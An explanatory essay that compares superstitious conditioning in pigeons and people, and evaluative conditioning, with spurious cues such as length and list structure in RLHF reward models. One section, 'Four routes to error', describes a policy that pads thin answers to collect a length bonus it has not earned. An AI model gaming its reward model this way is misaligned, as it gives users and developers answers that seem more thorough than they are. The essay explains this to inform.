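# Spurious cues in learned evaluators: animal conditioning and AI reward models

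## How can a learned evaluator come to reward the wrong thing?

A learned evaluator is a part of a brain or computer program that has learned from experience to score situations, objects or outputs as good or bad. An animal uses one when it heads for a place where it has found food before. AI companies build learned evaluators, called reward models, to score chatbots' answers. A learned evaluator learns from a teaching signal, such as food, illness or a human rater's choice between two answers. The signal does not directly show what makes an outcome good, so the evaluator can base its scores on a spurious correlate, which is a feature that accompanied the good outcome during learning but does not produce it.

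*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes how hungry pigeons behaved when a clock delivered food at regular intervals, regardless of what they were doing. One bird began turning counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, although the turning had no effect on the food.

Some preference models favour longer answers even when the extra words add little. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The first is ten words long: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The second takes 41 words to give the same three benefits, with "muscular fortification through resistance training" in place of stronger muscles, and adds little, though it does mention 30 minutes a day. On pairs of this type, the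 preference models tested, which included reward models and language models acting as judges, picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that while an older reward model favoured verbose answers, several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to put a short wrong answer above a long right one.

The circling and the extra score for padding may be different mistakes, though they look the same, because the two evaluators learn from different signals and by only partly similar rules.

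### Conditioning

In classical conditioning, an animal meets a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, and then something that matters to it without any training, such as food or a shock. After enough pairings, it responds to the tone alone. Psychologists call the tone the conditioned stimulus and the food the unconditioned stimulus, and they often call the procedure Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov, who first described it. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* lists other examples, such as a light that comes to produce a blink after being paired with a puff of air, and a taste that becomes aversive after being paired with nausea. Exposure to both stimuli isn't enough, because the response to the tone does not grow if the experimenter presents just as many tones and just as much food at random times relative to each other.

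In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike studied cats that had to solve puzzles and concluded that animals repeat actions that led to pleasant outcomes and drop those that led to unpleasant ones. He called this the law of effect. In modern laboratories, the action is often a lever press. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out that virtually all conditioning experiments involve both instrumental and Pavlovian learning, since an animal may walk somewhere because a cue there predicts food or because walking there has led to reward.

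What counts as an error depends on the kind of learning. In classical conditioning, the animal only has to predict the food correctly, but in instrumental conditioning it has to learn what its own action changes. Skinner's experiment doesn't fit neatly into either category. A clock delivered the food regardless of what the pigeons did, yet he explained their circling by saying that food had happened to follow it by chance.

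### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, on many such pairs to give any answer a single score, which is higher for the sort of answer people chose. Finally, they train the original language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same sequence in three steps, counting the instruction training as one and combining the comparisons with the reward model training.

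*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, describes the version that became standard. The team hired 40 contractors and collected their rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The team acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. Somewhat reassuringly, labellers who had contributed no training data liked the new model about as much as those who had.

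RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, which needs no learned evaluator. They use reward models for qualities a program can't check, such as tone, helpfulness or how much to explain, and spurious correlates are presumably hardest to catch there.

### How credit spreads over cues

An outcome usually follows many things at once. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding to which earlier cue, action or feature the outcome belongs. For classical conditioning the best-known answer is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Give each cue $i$ a weight $w_i$, which starts at zero. On every trial, each cue that is present changes by

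$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(r - \sum_{j\ \text{present}} w_j\Big)$$

where $r$ is the outcome (1 for food, 0 for none) and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The bracket is the prediction error: the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. A cue that is absent keeps its weight.

Sharp, who joined Wagner's laboratory as a graduate student in 1977, recalls in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) that an older equation computed a separate error for each cue. Rescorla and Wagner instead computed one error from the summed predictions of all the cues present. This small change overturned the old idea that closeness in time is enough to build an association. Under their rule, cues that occur together have to share the limited associative strength that the outcome supports.

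For example, a light and a tone might always appear together, followed by food, with a learning rate of 0.2. On the first trial the prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and each cue gains 0.2. On the second trial their combined prediction is 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and each gains 0.12.

| Trial | Summed prediction | Prediction error | Weight of each cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
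| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.497 |

After $n$ trials each weight is $0.5\,(1 - 0.6^n)$, so both end at 0.5. A light trained alone would have gone to 1.

Suppose that only the light matters, so food would come with the light alone but never with the tone alone. The evaluator gives each cue a weight of 0.5, when the tone should have 0 and the light 1. But as long as the two cues arrive together, its predictions are perfect, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. Any two weights that add up to 1 would predict the food equally well. The weights came out equal because both started at zero and changed at the same rate. With learning rates of 0.3 for the tone and 0.1 for the light, the useless tone would have ended at 0.75. Correcting the weights takes trials in which the cues appear separately. A single trial with the tone alone and no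 food produces an error of −0.5 and lowers the tone's weight to 0.4.

*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives this rule from the squared prediction error by moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent, the general method engineers use to train neural networks. The rule is an incomplete description of how animals learn. For example, it does not explain why an animal that has often heard a tone with no consequences is later slower to learn that the tone predicts food.

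It also has no notion of time within a trial. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, adds one. Every moment, or state, $s$ has a value $V(s)$: the reward to expect from then on, with later reward counting for less. When the learner moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and $V(s)$ moves by the learning rate times $\delta$. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; at 0 the rule reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's. Suppose a light already has value 1, a new tone comes just before it, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error on passing from tone to light is 0.9, so at a learning rate of 0.2 the tone gains 0.18 although no food arrived at that moment. Credit can travel backwards to earlier cues, then, including ones that have nothing to do with producing the food.

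Part of the brain appears to compute something close to $\delta$. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount a 1997 finding by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in the 1997 paper's macaque recordings fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not react when a fully expected reward arrived. This pattern is the dopamine prediction error. Later work has complicated it, since some dopamine neurons behave quite differently and dopamine also contributes to learning in which no reward occurs. Researchers disagree mostly about what the brain is predicting when these errors occur. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, they generally agree that brains learn from the gap between prediction and experience.

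### What a reward model fits

Raters supply choices, while a reward model has to supply scores, so the training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Lambert stresses that only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$ averaged over all the preference pairs.

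Consider what this does with length. Imagine pairs of answers that are equal in every other respect, where one is a unit longer (say, one sentence) and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. Let the score be a weight $w$ times the length. The best fit is the weight at which the predicted probability equals the observed share:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}} = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

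A 60–40 preference for an answer one unit longer grows with the difference in length, because the fitted weight applies to every further unit. The same fit predicts that an answer two units longer wins 69% of the time, five units longer 88%, and ten units longer 98%, though no rater expressed a preference that strong. Because everything goes into one number, length can also outweigh other qualities. If correct answers beat incorrect ones in 90% of otherwise equal pairs, the weight on correctness is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and a wrong answer six units longer than a right one gets the higher score.

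A real reward model is a large language model with a small scoring layer on top. It does not receive length as a separate input, and its scores need not increase linearly with length. The fit in the worked example shows only the direction in which such data would shift the scores.

Training a reward model also resembles conditioning. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair of answers changes a feature's weight by the product of three factors: the learning rate, one minus the probability the model had given to the rater's actual choice, and the difference between the two answers on that feature. As in conditioning, the update multiplies an error by a cue. When both answers are equally long, length gets no credit, much as an absent tone gets none. If the longer answers in the data are always also the more accurate ones, the pairs cannot determine how much credit belongs to length and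 how much to accuracy.

### Four routes to error

A learner with little experience can pick up a spurious cue by chance. Skinner's explanation of the circling was that the bird happened to be turning when the food came, so it turned more, which made it more likely to be turning at the next feeding. For a reward model, suppose ten preference pairs differ on an irrelevant feature, such as a semicolon in the first sentence. The response with the semicolon has a 17% probability of winning seven or more of the ten by chance, and seven wins would already give the semicolon a weight of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, which is twice the weight of length in the example above. Among a hundred such features, about seventeen would do as well. With 1,000 pairs the problem mostly disappears, because an irrelevant feature will then win between 47% and 53% of the time in about 19 cases out of 20. More data would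 less obviously help the pigeon, because its own behavior produces the data. If Skinner was right, every extra turn raised the chance that the next feeding would coincide with turning.

More data of the same sort does not correct the weight on a cue that reliably accompanies the cause. The light and the tone would still have a weight of 0.5 each after a million trials. Length is plausibly such a cue, because more comprehensive answers tend to be longer, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up length as a stand-in for comprehensiveness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, notes that longer answers appear disproportionately often among those that raters chose. To correct the weight, the evaluator needs cases in which the cue and the cause don't occur together, such as a tone without the light, or long answers that are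 bad and short ones that are good.

Even those cases won't help if the labels themselves favour the cue. A rater in a hurry may pick the answer with a numbered list because it is easy to skim, whatever the list contains. A reward model that then scores lists higher has learned correctly from faulty labels. An animal would be in a similar position if sweetness were its teaching signal for nourishment. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people had chosen the answer with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. A Bradley-Terry fit would give structure a weight of 0.64 if the answers were otherwise equal. But the answers weren't matched in other respects, so the raters may have liked lists as such, or the answers with lists may have been better, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

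Finally, a correct prediction can be used wrongly. When a key regularly lights up before food arrives, a pigeon starts to peck the key, though the food comes whether it pecks or not. The evaluator correctly predicts food from the light, but the prediction is then used to guide an action that has no effect on the food.

A learned evaluator can reward the wrong thing because a feature can predict quality without producing it. Suppose that half of a hundred answers are thorough and half are thin, and that 40 of the thorough ones are long but only 10 of the thin ones are. A long answer is then thorough 80% of the time, so a reward model that gives length some weight will agree more often than chance with raters who care only about thoroughness. If a policy learns that length scores well and pads every thin answer until it is long, there will be 90 long answers, and only 40 of them, or 44%, will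 be thorough. Thoroughness produced length in the original answers, so adding length doesn't make an answer thorough. The reward model learned from those original answers and still gives length the same weight, so it gives the 40 newly padded answers a bonus for thoroughness they don't have.

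## Do animals form superstitions from chance rewards?

In his 1948 experiment, Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned in circles, one kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung their head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been at all common before the feedings began.

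Skinner's explanation, which psychologists call accidental reinforcement, is that a reward strengthens whatever action it happens to follow, making that action more likely to be under way when the next reward arrives. Suppose a bird divides its time equally among five activities, so each has a 20% chance of being under way when food arrives. Suppose also that each feeding adds as much strength to the current activity as that activity had at the start. If the bird is turning at the first feeding, the chance that it will be turning at the second rises to two in six, or 33%. If it is turning then too, the chance rises to three in seven, or 43%. A bird that was tossing its head at the first feeding would instead be more likely to develop a habit of head-tossing.

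This arithmetic leaves out the turns that aren't followed by food, which weaken the habit. Feeding every fifteen seconds worked very well and feeding every minute much less well, partly, Skinner thought, because a bird makes many more unrewarded movements in a minute. Once a habit was established, he could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept repeating its movement at a high rate with food only every two minutes.

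Skinner's most striking evidence came from a bird that was fed once a minute, whose sharp head movement changed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded the hops mechanically and then stopped the food. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. When the free food returned, so did the hopping. Skinner stopped the food again until the hopping died out, then restarted it, and the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping. This fits Skinner's account, because a ritual that forms by chance can be different the second time. But the evidence comes from one bird, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, point out that its hopping is the only behaviour for which Skinner's paper gives quantitative data.

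### What pigeons do between feedings

Other laboratories soon repeated the observation, and for two decades few people questioned the explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, then recorded what pigeons did second by second between feedings. Four of their six birds got food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about eight seconds. The other two had to peck a key for it. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of activity.

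The behaviour fell into two classes. Interim activities, such as turning, flapping the wings or pecking the floor, came soon after a feeding and varied from bird to bird. The terminal response started later, six to eight seconds after food on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until the next food arrived. All four birds on free food ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

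Accidental reinforcement does not easily explain why all four birds ended up pecking, since each had a different history of coincidences. How the pecking began is even harder for Skinner's account to explain. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder, and this was also what they were most often doing when food came. By Skinner's rule, this behavior should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird made the switch between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier one. Skinner's account could explain why pecking lasted once it had started, since food regularly followed it, but not why it replaced a behavior that food had also been following.

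The birds also predicted the food well. On the irregular schedule, the gap between feedings was never between 13 and 21 seconds, and two of the birds reduced their terminal response at about that point in the interval. So the learned evaluator, which here tracked how soon food would come, was more or less correct. Staddon and Simmelhag explained most of the pecking as stimulus substitution: pigeons peck at food, and the time just before a feeding comes to act as a substitute for food. They did not think this explained every case. Informal observations in several laboratories had found other long-lasting terminal responses.

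In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, a 1985 report of nine experiments, Timberlake and Lucas added a third possible explanation, that frequent feeding may trigger a ready-made set of food-seeking movements that all pigeons share. If so, different birds should behave alike, as they should under stimulus substitution, but they need not peck.

In the first experiment, four pigeons got free food every 15 seconds in a large chamber, and all four behaved similarly. After eating, they tended to circle away from the feeder, then return to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it with their feet. None of them pecked it. Several of these movements match rituals Skinner described, so he may have mistaken parts of one shared pattern for separate habits.

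Timberlake and Lucas then trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles before switching them to free food, so that the trained action would probably coincide by chance with some feedings. Both actions soon gave way to the usual stepping and bobbing, although the birds trained to turn kept moving around more than the others. Skinner's extinction test didn't support his explanation either. After 12 sessions without food, four birds stood still nearly all the time, but they resumed their old behaviour when the food returned.

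Rewards did have some influence. When Timberlake and Lucas withheld food from birds that were near the feeder, all four still developed the wall behaviour, but it later declined in three of them.

Stimulus substitution also fit the results poorly. Only two of four birds pecked during 50 sessions, and those two did so in about a fifth of the observations. Two of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds were pecking by the eighth session, so the length of training can't fully explain the disagreement. The third explanation fit better, particularly when Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to the middle of the floor. Two of four birds then walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons search for scattered grain. But the other two still spent time at a wall, and Timberlake and Lucas admitted they did not know how bumping and stepping along a wall fits into a pigeon's natural way of getting food.

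### What is left for chance to explain

Past rewards seem to affect a bird's behaviour most in the seconds just after it has eaten. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, tracked the heads of three pigeons by camera. With free food every 15 seconds, the birds stayed near the feeder wall and moved back and forth, as Timberlake and Lucas's had. The team then rewarded them for raising their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the chamber, which none of them had done before. When the food became free again, the birds settled into heading towards the sphere after eating and returning to the feeder wall before the next delivery. Two of them still did this reliably after 20 and 33 sessions, and the third was less consistent.

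Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the trip to the sphere survived because food always came at the end of the sequence. They also noticed that the food was never completely independent of behaviour, in their experiment or in Skinner's original one, because a bird standing at the feeder when the hopper arrived got to eat sooner and for longer. This would draw every bird towards the feeder late in the interval, while chance would have more influence on what it did earlier.

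Skinner stood by his account. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he repeated the demonstration many times and always expected "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning one whose form nobody could predict. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, raises a fairer objection: the later experiments concentrated on settled behaviour, so they may not be true replications. Chance could have more influence in the first few minutes. But Timberlake and Lucas saw the wall pattern within the first two sessions, and their impression was that the birds' behaviour became more alike with training, whereas accumulating accidents should have made it more varied.

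Skinner was right that pigeons repeat useless movements when free food comes often enough. His claim that accident determines which movement they repeat has mostly failed, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude much the same in their review. Chance may still influence the details. Timberlake and Lucas's birds had recognisable individual styles, some scratching more and others swinging their necks more, and nobody has shown whether early coincidences caused those differences.

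### When an irrelevant light gains control

Chance rewards may affect animals' responses to cues more than their choice of movements. In a 1957 experiment, W. H. Morse and Skinner trained pigeons to peck an orange disc for food that became available at irregular times, every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour, the disc turned blue for four minutes. The blue light was unrelated to the food, but some birds came to peck consistently faster while it was on and others much more slowly. Morse and Skinner called the faster pecking a positive sensory superstition (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024).

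The numbers make this plausible. On that schedule, food would arrive during the blue light only about once every seven and a half hours. If that happened in the first hour, the bird would have been fed at a rate of 15 times an hour under blue light, compared with about twice an hour under orange. A learner that gave much weight to recent experience would be badly misled and would need many more hours of blue light to correct the mistake.

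Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a red light, and food available about once a minute. Both birds pecked faster while the light was on at one stage and slower at another. In one bird the effect kept changing direction, as one would expect if it followed the latest run of coincidences. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to periods when food had often arrived during the light. He thought the slower pecking began as a reaction to the light itself, which food then happened to reinforce.

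Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that a light paired with food can make pigeons peck even if no action is reinforced. They may well be right, but either way a cue with no bearing on the food would have gained its influence by coincidence. The main weakness is that two pigeons are too few to show how common this is.

### Chance rewards in people

Ono had earlier tried Skinner's procedure on people, in a 1987 experiment described by Ingvarsson and Fernandez. Twenty students sat in front of three levers while rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, regardless of what the students did. Only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. In more recent experiments by Rey and colleagues, three of nine students briefly responded more when rewards came at random times, but the effect did not reappear when the team repeated the condition with the same students.

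Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, had more success with two buttons. Presses on one produced a reward every 30 seconds on average, while presses on the other never did. Most people pressed both. Someone who pressed the useless button and then the working one would sometimes get a reward a moment later, and could conclude that pressing both had produced it. When Catania and Cutts made rewards unavailable for a short time after each switch between buttons, people stopped pressing the useless one. This is decent evidence that people had pressed it because rewards came soon afterward, although the delay may also have made it easier to see which button worked.

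Effects are stronger when people are asked what they believe. An illusion of causality is a belief that one event produces another when the two are unrelated, often that one's own actions are working. Aeschleman and colleagues told some participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing the participants did affected the words. In one experiment the word appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, and in another every 15 seconds or never. The participants who rarely or never saw "bad" were the most confident that they had found a way to control it, because almost anything they tried was followed by its absence, and they would have had to stop using their method to find out that it did nothing.

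People don't always overrate their influence, though. In a 1985 experiment by Chatlosh and colleagues, students tapped a telegraph key and rated how much the tapping caused an outcome, and their ratings roughly matched the true probabilities. A rating is also different from a habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that people who can talk may invent a rule to explain a coincidence and then follow it, which differs from the automatic strengthening Skinner proposed.

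Outside the laboratory, therapists treating self-injury and other problem behaviour sometimes give attention, treats or breaks on a timer instead of in response to the behaviour. Readers of Skinner worried that some rewards would arrive just after an outburst and keep the outbursts going. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, this seems to be rare. A meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues found that the timed rewards greatly reduced problem behaviour, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

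Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, use accidental reinforcement to explain why people feel free. Despite its title, the paper has no participants and no data. They assume that prior causes determine every action, and propose that the brain prepares and predicts a movement before the person is aware of deciding on it. In their account, a correct prediction is rewarding in itself, and repeated pairings of preparation and movement leave people feeling that they chose what they did. They cite an experiment in which people believed they were moving on-screen bars that were not connected to their brain activity. The experiment shows that a sense of control can be false, but not that reinforcement created it. Kansala and colleagues also take it as settled that food reinforces whichever action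 came just before it, which is the part of Skinner's account that the later pigeon experiments did most to undermine.

### When a false connection is worth its cost

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko argued in 2009 that natural selection can favour animals that act on false connections, as long as this also leads them to act on enough real ones. If trying a habit takes a bird one unit of energy and a habit that produces food brings in 20, any habit with more than a 1 in 20 chance of working is worth trying. A bird that tries ten habits, one of which works, uses 10 units and gains 20. Although nine of its habits are superstitions, it ends up 10 units ahead of a bird that waits for proof and tries none.

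The bird would do even better if it dropped the nine useless habits, so the argument for keeping all ten is strongest where it is hard or dangerous to find out which one works. A bird that flies off at every rustle in the grass can only learn which rustles are harmless by staying put, and one mistake could kill it. Skinner's pigeons faced no such risk, since a bird that stopped turning would still have got its food. A useless ritual is also poor evidence of a mistaken belief, because the bird with ten habits could correctly put the odds that each one works at 1 in 10 and still perform them all.

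In a 1978 experiment, Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons can tell what they have caused. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe describe and repeat the experiment in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* Killeen's pigeons pecked a lit key that sometimes went dark because of a peck and sometimes by itself. The bird then chose between two side keys. Choosing one was rewarded if the bird's peck had turned off the light, and choosing the other was rewarded if it hadn't. The pigeons were right 80 to 90% of the time. When Killeen rewarded one answer more than the other, they chose it more often. He concluded that an animal may act as if it had caused something because that answer brings more reward, even when it can tell the difference.

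The 2023 replication used six pigeons and added a condition in which they judged whether they had caused a delivery of food. The birds could again tell fairly well whether they had turned off a light, but with food their accuracy was close to chance. This seems to support Skinner, whose pigeons also received food, but the birds had to eat for three seconds before answering and may have forgotten in that time whether they had caused the delivery. Killeen and Smith had found in 1984 that accuracy fell as feeding time grew. The birds also showed no general tendency to answer that they had caused the event, which Gomes-Ng and colleagues see as somewhat at odds with the idea that animals are predisposed to assume a causal connection. However, correct answers of both kinds earned similar amounts of food, so a pigeon weighing the consequences of each answer would have had no reason to favour either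 one.

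## Why do people come to like things that were merely paired with something pleasant?

Coincidence can change what people like as well as what they do. Someone who sees an unfamiliar soft drink next to pictures of puppies a few times may like the drink slightly more afterwards. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, which means a change in how much someone likes a thing because it appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. The drink is the conditioned stimulus and the puppies are the unconditioned stimulus. Unlike Skinner's pigeons, the person only has to look.

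Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, used eight drawings of cars that a small pilot group had rated as close to neutral. For each participant, a computer randomly assigned every car to either pleasant or unpleasant sounds. In the ordinary version of the task, a car appeared on the screen for one second as a sound began to play, ten times for each car. Participants then rated how much they liked each car on a scale from −100 to 100, and they gave higher ratings to the cars that had come with pleasant sounds. The cars' looks can't explain the difference, because an attractive car was as likely to get unpleasant sounds as pleasant ones.

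The effect is moderate. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average difference of 0.52 standard deviations. If two groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower one about 64% of the time. About 70% of the variation between results reflected real differences and not sampling error. Effects were larger when people knew which things had been paired and when they could consciously see the pleasant or unpleasant stimulus. They were also larger in people's own ratings than in indirect tests, which infer liking from measures such as reaction times. More pairings strengthen the effect up to a point. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which it stopped growing after about 20.

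### Liking and expecting

People who repeatedly get an electric shock after seeing a picture learn to expect the shock, and they also come to dislike the picture. Psychologists can separate the two effects by extinction, which means showing the picture many times without the shock. *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning* describes two shock experiments that measured both effects at once. They measured expectation by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and dislike by affective priming, which tests how a glimpse of the picture affects how quickly people judge other things good or bad. The skin response faded during extinction, but the dislike did not.

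Other experiments have given mixed results on whether liking survives extinction. Hofmann and colleagues found smaller effects after extinction than before it. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, proposed that extinction changes the judgements people report without changing the underlying evaluation. Ratings fell among people who rated the cue both before and after seeing it alone, but not among people who rated it only once. An indirect test showed no fall either. Perhaps being asked the same question twice makes people think that something should have changed.

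Indirect tests are often noisy, so they could easily miss a small decline. *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* used a more sensitive indirect test with 2,181 participants and still found no evidence of extinction on that test. A smaller recent experiment, *Acquisition and Extinction of Directly and Indirectly Learned Preferences*, found a similar split among 50 people, whose ratings weakened after extinction while their scores on a reaction-time test did not. It also found that when two neutral things had appeared together and one of them later appeared with something pleasant, people came to like the other a little more too.

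This persistence isn't obviously irrational, because seeing a soft drink without puppies doesn't contradict the impression that the drink is nice, in the way that seeing a picture without a shock contradicts the expectation of a shock. People do come to like the drink less if it is later paired with something unpleasant, or if their opinion of the original pleasant thing worsens. For example, they tend to like a brand less if the smiling man shown beside it turns out to be a thief. Otherwise, the effect can last for days or weeks.

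Some psychologists have also argued that liking depends on the number of pairings and not on contingency, which is how much more likely the pleasant thing is with the cue than without it. Suppose one brand appears 20 times, always with puppies, and another appears 200 times, but only 20 times with puppies. Someone learning to predict puppies should expect them every time the first brand appears and a tenth of the time the second does. If only the number of pairings matters, the person should like both brands equally.

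Purkis and Lipp (2010), in *Stimulus competition in pre/post and online ratings in an evaluative learning design*, point out that if liking does not depend on contingency, it should also not have to be divided among cues that appear together, as associative strength is under Rescorla and Wagner's rule. Blocking is one test of this. The experimenter trains one cue until it fully predicts the outcome, then adds a second cue. Under their rule, the second cue should gain almost nothing because no prediction error is left.

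*Evaluative Conditioning is Insensitive to Blocking* (Beckers, de Vicq and Baeyens, 2009) tested for blocking in a candy game and concluded that the preferences people acquired were not susceptible to it. Tests of specific impressions also found no sign of overshadowing, in which a cue gains less because another accompanies it. People who see a cartoon person with an apple rate that person as healthier, and they do so just as much when a second person is in the picture. I would treat these results with some caution, because failing to find competition between cues does not show that it never happens.

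In *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, De Houwer (2007) treats evaluative conditioning as an effect that more than one process may produce. This could explain the conflicting findings, since liking might then depend on awareness or survive extinction in one experiment and not in another.

### Association or belief

On the associative view, liking can change automatically. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) favour a version called implicit misattribution, in which the puppies produce a pleasant feeling and a person looking at the drink mistakes it for a feeling about the drink. This should work best when the person doesn't notice where the feeling came from. On the propositional view, people notice that the drink appears with the puppies, form a belief about how the two are related, and like the drink more because of that belief. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018)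 defend a combination of the two views in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*. They argue that associations can form without awareness and that beliefs also influence what people say they like.

If beliefs matter, the same pairing should have different effects depending on what people think it means. *What Causes What* (2026) tested this in two experiments with 680 people, who saw food brands together with facial expressions. The pairings affected liking more when participants understood that the brand had caused the expression than when they understood that the expression had caused the brand to appear. The number of pairings alone can't explain this difference. In the first experiment, the difference appeared only in participants' own ratings. In the second, where the expressions stood for physical comfort or discomfort, it also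 appeared in a reaction-time test.

Most of the dispute has been about awareness, because only the associative view allows liking to change when people haven't noticed the pairing. The best-known evidence that it can comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a particular cartoon character appears. A second character repeatedly appears with pleasant words and images, and a third with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio found that people came to prefer the second character to the third even if they later reported no awareness of the pairings.

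In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. They published their analysis plan in advance, and Olson and Fazio helped design the replication. Each participant saw 430 brief displays, 40 of which contained a critical pairing, and later made quick choices between characters.

The result depended on who counted as unaware. Under the original rule, people counted as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions. Among the 1,340 who didn't, the effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.12 standard deviations. Three broader definitions of awareness excluded more people, and the effect in those who remained was between 0.03 and 0.05, not distinguishable from zero.

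The original rule classified roughly 330 people as unaware, but they had mentioned some systematic pairing, so one of the broader rules classified them as aware. The aware group under that broader rule had an effect of 0.33. If these 330 people were typical of that group, they would account for about two thirds of the total effect among those the original rule classified as unaware. However, the four estimates did not differ significantly, so the replication doesn't rule out a very small effect among unaware people. Moran and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of 0.03 with 80% probability would take 8,723 participants.

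People asked afterwards what they noticed may have noticed a pairing and forgotten it. Heycke and colleagues instead made some of their cars hard to see by showing them for 17 milliseconds. Participants identified these cars from eight options 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing and 88% for cars shown for a second. In two experiments, participants showed no conditioning to the briefly shown cars. A third experiment, which showed cars for 20 milliseconds, found some indication of an effect, so even this approach hasn't given an entirely clear answer.

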